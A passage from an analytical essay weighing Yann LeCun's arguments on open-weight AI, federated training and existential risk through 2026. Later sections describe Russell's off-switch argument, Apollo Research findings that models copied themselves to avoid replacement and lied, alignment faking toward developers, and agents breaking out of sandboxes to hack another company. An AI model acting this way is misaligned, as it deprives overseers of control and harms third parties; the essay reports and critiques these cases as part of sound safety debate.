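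Meta partly reversed course in August 2026. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company had released Muse Glimmer, a family of small open-weight models for laptops, and said it planned to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model on the market. Zuckerberg published an essay arguing, as LeCun had in Paris, that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, asked why Meta thought anyone could control something so much smarter than people, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

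Nolan suggests that Meta may have been trying to regain momentum after its recent models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Meta's enthusiasm for openness has depended on its competitive position. LeCun kept making the same argument after he left the company, so his enthusiasm has not depended on Meta's position.

Events in 2026 also strengthened his warning about depending on a few suppliers. In June, an American decision suspended foreign users' access to some of Anthropic's tools, Maddyness reported. The restriction, which LeCun complained about, applied to closed models. He told the VivaTech fair in Paris that several governments had spoken to him about wanting control over their own AI, and that they were right. TechCentral.ie reports that he contrasted the closed American models with the new Chinese ones, many of which anyone can download.

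American companies were already using the Chinese models. Airbnb runs its own versions of Alibaba's Qwen on US servers to help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models, and neither company had paid the Chinese developers.

These figures come from the House chairmen's report of 20 November 2026, which attributes the models' popularity to low cost, easy customisation and performance close to the best. LeCun had given the UN much the same reasons for the market demand for open platforms. But being only close to the best means that open models had still not overtaken proprietary ones almost two years after the Paris summit.

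The chairmen compare the trend to Huawei's telecoms equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and then had to remove at great public expense. The comparison overlooks that Airbnb holds a copy of Qwen that Alibaba cannot switch off or make more expensive, and that running it in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending user data to China. But Airbnb cannot easily check how Alibaba's training choices affect the model's behaviour, and the chairmen warn that ordinary tests may miss these effects. LeCun shares part of this concern. According to French Tech Journal, he has said that countries need models that are not preconditioned to fit Chinese political views.

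LeCun's prediction that rivalry would make governments hostile to open models has partly come true. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the chairmen want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. But they also want the United States to build its own open-weight models, which is close to what LeCun asked of governments in Paris.

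### One model trained in many countries

As an alternative to American and Chinese models, LeCun proposes that countries jointly train one large model, each using its own computers and keeping its own data at home. HEC Paris records him saying at Palaiseau only that open platforms needed to be built collaboratively. He says he raised the detailed proposal at the UN Security Council about 18 months before his June 2026 keynote, and he described it again in July 2025.

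Engineers call this federated training. In each round, a coordinator sends every participant the same copy of the model. Each participant trains its copy on its own data and sends back the updated parameters, but not the data. The coordinator averages the parameters, usually giving more weight to participants with more data, and sends out the result for the next round.

A real model has billions of parameters, but two are enough to show the arithmetic:

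| | Share of data | First parameter | Second parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared model at the start | | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Country A after local training | 60% | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| Country B after local training | 30% | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Country C after local training | 10% | 2.2 | 0.4 |
| New shared model | | 2.32 | 1.24 |

The new first parameter is 0.6 × 2.6 + 0.3 × 1.8 + 0.1 × 2.2 = 2.32. Country C's data pulled the second parameter down from 1.0 to 0.4, but in the shared model it went up, and it would have risen to 1.07 even if each country had counted equally. In a large model, different countries may mostly change different parameters, so a small country's changes won't necessarily be overridden as clearly as they are here, but choosing the weights still means deciding whose data matters most.

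A model with 70 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, and sending it over a connection of one gigabit per second takes about 19 minutes each way. Developers training inside one data centre usually combine updates after every step. Over that connection, the transfers alone would take about seven years for 100,000 steps. Participants therefore have to train for many steps between exchanges, and their copies of the model diverge in the meantime.

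The parameters can also reveal the data. Suppose one training example passes through a simple layer that computes y = Wx + b, where x is the input, W the weights and b an added constant. The training signal for each row of W is x multiplied by the signal for the matching entry of b. Anyone who sees both signals can divide the first by the second and recover x exactly. Training on many examples makes this recovery less exact, but large models also memorise some passages word for word. Adding random noise to the updates protects the data better but somewhat lowers the model's quality.

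Someone also has to decide what goes into the shared model. LeCun is chief science adviser to the AI Alliance, a non-profit coalition of more than 200 organisations that launched Project Tapestry in April 2026 to try out his idea. At a planning meeting in Paris that May, the engineers discussed letting maintainers review each contribution and remove it later if necessary, according to the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry · Workshop Report*. Cryptographic methods can protect each country's data by hiding its update inside the total, but then reviewers can't inspect the update. Removing an old contribution is also difficult, because everyone has since trained on top of it.

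The AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* (2026) reports the first results, from September. Organisations in India, Australia and the United States trained and tuned shared models across four sites without moving any training data. Halving the number of merges while keeping total training the same made the result about a third worse. The Indian site had more computing power and finished its data first, so it merged only a couple of updates from its Australian partner. When a site lost its connection, the others could continue with the latest update they had.

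The experiment on culture was less encouraging. Further training on culturally grounded data changed how a model answered surveys about values, but did not significantly change how it behaved in open-ended use. Cohere (2026), a Canadian AI company, found a possible reason in developers' training data. Cultural material is much more common in the text used for initial training than in the later data that turns a model into an assistant, much of which is mathematics and code. A country could contribute its literature to the shared model and still get an assistant that behaves like everybody else's, unless it also controls the later training. Tapestry's design allows that control by letting each participant build and own its version.

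LeCun told the UN that such a collaboration could surpass proprietary systems. Tapestry plans to train a small model from scratch by the end of 2026 and to attempt a frontier model no earlier than summer 2027, if it can find the money, computing power and data.

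## Existential risk and the agenda of the earlier safety summits

LeCun made his best-known remark about existential risk in Paris, 20 months before the summit. At a Meta event there on 13 June 2023, he told the BBC that talk of AI threatening humanity was "preposterously ridiculous", as Digital Trends reported. He called the fear of an AI takeover "a projection of human nature on machines".

LeCun said there was "no question" that machines would eventually outsmart people, according to *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023). But he thought this was many years away, that such a machine would still run in a data centre with an off switch, and that people wouldn't build one they knew to be unsafe. The same week as his remarks, 42 per cent of the 119 chief executives who answered a survey at a Yale meeting said AI could destroy humanity within five to ten years,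 a sign that the fear he was dismissing had spread well beyond researchers.

### His complaint about Bletchley

As Britain prepared for its AI Safety Summit in late 2023, LeCun posted that the prime minister had caught "Existential Fatalistic Risk from AI Delusion disease", or EFRAID, according to ITPro. He objected that governments were treating a speculative danger as a present one. In June of that year, he had compared the worry to asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before turbojets existed. He has also written that "we are discussing the sex of angels" until someone has a semi-credible design for human-level AI.

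The turbojet comparison supports his argument less than he suggests. Frank Whittle filed a patent for a turbojet in January 1930, so an engineer could already have asked sensible questions about how the engine might fail. The Bletchley summit also covered dangers that don't depend on human-level AI, such as a chatbot helping terrorists make weapons of mass destruction.

According to The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown*, LeCun also warned that regulating AI research in the name of safety could lead to "regulatory capture", where established companies use the rules to keep out competitors. He blamed a "superiority complex" among leading companies that thought only they could be trusted with AI.

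The events of 2024 fit his theory badly, although a large company can afford compliance costs that would ruin a small one. When California's legislature passed a bill requiring the largest developers to guard against catastrophic harm, OpenAI and Google opposed it, as did Meta, and the governor vetoed it. Its supporters included Bengio and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, neither of whom had a leading AI company to protect. The promises that companies made at Bletchley and Seoul were voluntary, and Meta signed up at Seoul. A danger can also be real even if a company exaggerates it for profit.

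### What he said about it in Paris

None of the published accounts of the summit week quotes LeCun on human extinction or on the agenda at Bletchley or Seoul. IP Paris does not list existential risk among the topics of his filmed interview with doctoral students. The recordings could still contain a remark on these subjects that no reporter quoted.

The closest evidence comes from *What happened at the Paris AI Summit*, a set of slides by Alistair Knott, a computer scientist at Victoria University of Wellington. Knott reports that LeCun called AI regulation "medieval" at the science days and said Europe "has nothing to offer" cutting-edge AI research, but doesn't give the full sentences. The second remark is hard to reconcile with LeCun's praise for Meta's Paris laboratory, and Knott may have shortened a warning about what regulation would do to Europe. "Medieval" is easier to believe, since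 LeCun used the word repeatedly in 2026 about limits on access to AI. At the science days he may have meant all AI regulation, or only the regulation of research that he criticised to AFP.

LeCun brought up the "superiority complex" again that week at the FAIR anniversary. heise online quotes him calling it a common disease in some Silicon Valley circles and saying that people who have it think they have a monopoly on good ideas and suspect fraud when someone else has one. He said this a few weeks after DeepSeek released R1, so it sounds like a comment on American reactions to a Chinese competitor rather than on safety advocates.

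In his keynote, LeCun asked for systems that were "controllable and safe by design", according to Language Log's transcript. This implies he thought a badly designed system could be unsafe. Together with his appeal to governments to leave research alone, it suggests he still saw safety as a job for engineers, as he had in 2023. But he could have been thinking only of ordinary accidents, so the phrase is weak evidence of his views on extinction risk that week.

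### Why he expects no takeover

LeCun has explained over several years, in interviews and posts, why he is confident. His first point is that current systems are far from human-level intelligence. If LLMs can't reach that level, as he argued at Palaiseau, making them bigger won't produce a machine that can outwit everyone.

The trouble with this argument is that a system can be dangerous without being good at everything. A program that was better than any person at breaking into computers could do enormous damage even if it couldn't load a dishwasher. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute made a related point at another conference in Paris that week. According to Knott's notes, he said the danger was competent AI, whether or not it was conscious or evil.

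LeCun's own exceptions make this harder to dismiss. In his UN keynote of June 2026, transcribed in *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026), he said that LLMs can invent new things in coding and mathematics because a computer can check the results. He added that AI systems can improve themselves in almost no other field. But AI research consists largely of coding and mathematics, so progress in those two fields could speed up progress in the rest.

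LeCun also claims that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2024 that this desire belongs to social species, and that orangutans, which are clever but largely solitary, don't have it. His argument is a good answer to anyone who expects a machine to seek power for its own sake.

Russell argues that a machine may seek control because control helps with almost any other goal. His standard example is a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. Suppose someone will switch it off on the way with probability p. The robot succeeds with probability 1 − p if it leaves its off switch alone, and always succeeds if it disables the switch first. It will therefore disable the switch whenever p is above zero, even though it has no survival instinct.

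In a 2019 Facebook debate, Stuart Russell argued that a robot built only to fetch coffee would disable its off switch, because it couldn't fetch the coffee if someone switched it off. LeCun replied that people would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to build a very powerful machine without putting safeguards in its objective. In the coffee example, the designers could give the robot one point for fetching the coffee and deduct g points for touching the switch. If p is the probability that someone would otherwise switch the robot off before it fetched the coffee, the robot would leave the switch alone as long as g was greater than p.

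This protects the switch, but the robot gains just as much by locking the door or sending the person on an errand. It loses points for these actions only if the designers anticipated them, and a better planner will find more that they missed. The guardrails in LeCun's objective-driven systems would have the same problem, and nobody has shown how to write them for a machine that understands the world better than its designers do.

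Two experiments published in December 2024 suggested that Russell's concern might apply to LLMs. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, told models in a fictional scenario that they were about to be shut down or replaced. Some, including OpenAI's o1 and a version of Anthropic's Claude, tried to copy themselves to another server, and sometimes lied about it. Anthropic and Redwood Research found that a version of Claude would strategically mislead its developers during training. Apollo's results show that a model can resist being replaced without an evolved urge to dominate. They don't show how often this would happen in ordinary use, because the scenario was artificial and in many of the tests the researchers had told the models to pursue their goal at all costs.

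LeCun expects engineers to make AI safe gradually, as they did with aircraft. He has written that getting it slightly wrong may hurt some people, as cars and planes have, "but will not wipe out humanity". He repeated the aviation comparison in July 2025, according to Digital Watch.

Aviation did become very safe, but investigators learned much of what they know from crashes. Learning from accidents works only if people survive to fix the fault, and those who fear losing control of AI doubt that they would get a second chance. An AI system might also find ways around its inspectors, which an aircraft can't do. Governments helped make flying safe by certifying aircraft and requiring investigations, which is closer to what Tegmark wanted for AI than to leaving safety to developers.

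LeCun would reply that progress will be gradual enough for people to notice mistakes and correct them. But his safer systems may not arrive in time. AMI Labs does not expect a product for around five years, whereas companies already let LLM agents write software and use computers on their own. If LLMs are intrinsically unsafe, as he maintains in the 2026 French Tech Journal interview *Yann LeCun on What Comes After LLMs*, a better design in the laboratory offers little protection from the agents people are using now.

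### His opponents that week

The two researchers who shared the Turing Award with LeCun were among his most prominent opponents. Bengio, whose plenary at Palaiseau was scheduled for the afternoon after LeCun's, said in an interview shortly before the summit that recent research had found "emergent self-preservation goals" in AI systems. He also said that companies had a strong commercial reason to keep building systems with goals of their own. He wanted governments to apply the precautionary principle, which means acting against a grave danger before scientists agree on how likely it is.

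At the first conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which Russell helped lead, Hinton argued that LLMs understand language in much the same way as people. This challenges the first step in LeCun's argument, because his confidence rests partly on LLMs lacking understanding.

Tegmark told the same conference that specialised tools could provide the benefits of AI, including in healthcare, without anyone building AGI. He cited drug regulation as proof that governments can make companies demonstrate safety first, and joked that a sandwich shop near OpenAI faced more safety standards than the company did. He and LeCun agreed that nobody had AGI yet, but Tegmark thought it was close and wanted governments to prevent it, while LeCun was telling researchers how to build something like it.

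Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, attended the leaders' summit and called it a "missed opportunity". He expected AI to amount to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" as early as 2026 or 2027, so he thought governments had too little time for a summit that put off the hard questions. Russell had complained beforehand that safety looked "downgraded", and thought France was signalling that it wouldn't put obligations on companies doing business there.

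### How the summit's agenda changed

Russell was right that the agenda had changed. At Seoul, governments and companies had agreed to use the Paris summit to define risk thresholds that would call for an international response. France instead made safety one part of a much wider programme, and AI escaping human control was not on the agenda. Anne Bouverot, Macron's envoy, said there was "no evidence of that risk today" and that Bletchley had taken place during "a bit of a science fiction moment".

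LeCun could have said the same, and he had sat on the French AI commission that Bouverot co-chaired before she took charge of the summit. That gave him a chance to influence her, but the accounts of the summit don't credit him with the change. France had other reasons for it, including a wish to promote Mistral, its leading AI company. Many critics of Bletchley also had very different aims from LeCun's. Researchers such as Sandra Wachter at Oxford and Margaret Mitchell at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, objected that the focus on existential risk was drawing attention away from other harms, such as bias and disinformation. Someone who holds that view may want stricter rules for AI products already on sale.

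The final statement, which 58 countries signed, contained nothing concrete about AI risks, according to Knott. It also left out Bengio's International AI Safety Report, which governments had commissioned at Bletchley. An account on AI for Good, a United Nations platform, called the report "somewhat out of kilter" with a summit that preferred "tools not rules".

The United States and the United Kingdom both refused to sign the summit declaration, for different reasons. The British government said it did not deal well enough with national security or offer enough practical clarity on global governance. J. D. Vance, the American vice-president, told delegates he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety. He asked whether safety regulations requested by a "massive incumbent" would benefit the public or the incumbent. LeCun's argument about regulatory capture is very similar, but the idea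 was common among technology investors and Vance could have got it elsewhere.

Tegmark called the summit "a real belly-flop" and thought the organisers were almost trying to undo Bletchley. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, complained of "boosterism", and speakers at a workshop for national AI safety institutes called the summit a wasted opportunity. A commentary in Tech Policy Press, however, welcomed the lack of attention to what it called "far-fetched risks", and eTrade for all thought the summit had brought clarity to the debate. DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025) treated the focus on economic growth as a significant change in policy. Wildeford, in *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, agreed that the mood had shifted but predicted that it would shift again.

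### The argument in 2026

LeCun sounded relaxed at the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. He said in Digital Watch's *Fireside Conversation* (2026) that machines will eventually surpass people in all domains, possibly after his lifetime, and that this is "not going to be an event". He expected everyone to manage a staff of intelligent machines, and saw no problem if the staff were smarter than the manager, since professors and politicians already work that way.

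But a politician's advisers need their salaries, can go to prison, and have colleagues of roughly equal ability who may notice if they cheat. A manager of a much more capable machine would have none of these protections unless engineers had found substitutes for them. Daou (2026), in *Safety vs Innovation?*, compared LeCun with Bengio at the time of the summit and concluded that both were right, because the world needs safety and innovation. The world does need both, but a government can't follow both men when it decides whether a company may release a powerful model's weights.

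By June, LeCun was much angrier. French Tech Journal reports that at VivaTech he accused companies like Anthropic of "basically lobbying to essentially make open source illegal", and said anyone who blocked the technology as too dangerous was being a "medieval obscurantist". He compared security fears with the early days of email, which brought spam and scams that people learned to handle. Yet in the same week he defended foreigners' access to Anthropic's models against the American government. TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026) quotes his position as "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no."

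In July, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face on their own, one of several incidents that year in which agents went beyond what their developers intended. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) quotes LeCun as saying he had "zero concerns" about them. He said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and blamed the sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, which he called "leaky and horribly designed".

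LeCun may well be right about the sandboxes, and an OpenAI safety researcher had also criticised AI laboratories' grasp of cybersecurity. But an agent that breaks into another company's systems while doing exactly what someone asked is a good example of the problem Russell describes. LeCun's explanation also depends on developers building reliable sandboxes, though he says many of them don't understand security.

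The off switch LeCun relied on in 2023 has a similar weakness, because someone has to notice that a system is misbehaving before they can switch it off. That becomes harder when agents work unsupervised for long stretches and act faster than anyone can read what they are doing.

*얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) reported that LeCun, in Seoul on 12 October, called an AI takeover science fiction and opposed calls to slow development. He said that with proper safety standards, developing AI was safer than building jet aircraft, and that developers could fine-tune LLMs not to give dangerous answers. At Palaiseau he had criticised LLMs for relying on fine-tuning for their safety, and in June he had told the UN that someone could always find a prompt to get around it. These positions are consistent if he believes fine-tuning is enough for today's models but too weak for more capable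 ones, but in that case his reassurance will no longer hold as the models improve.

LeCun's dispute with Amodei had become personal by then. He told Forlini that Amodei was "completely deluded" and called AI executives' warnings of extinction "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". On 22 November he wrote that Amodei had been "hyping the dangers" since GPT-2 to make open models illegal and stay in control, according to *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud* (Faisal, 2026).

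The GPT-2 example supports LeCun. OpenAI, where Amodei then worked, held back the full model in February 2019 because it feared misuse, then released it that November after finding no strong evidence of misuse. But LeCun was responding to a video of Amodei telling Congress in 2023 that nobody can monitor or take back a model once its weights are public. Amodei's claim is true whatever his motives were, and Anthropic says it never sought a ban on open models.
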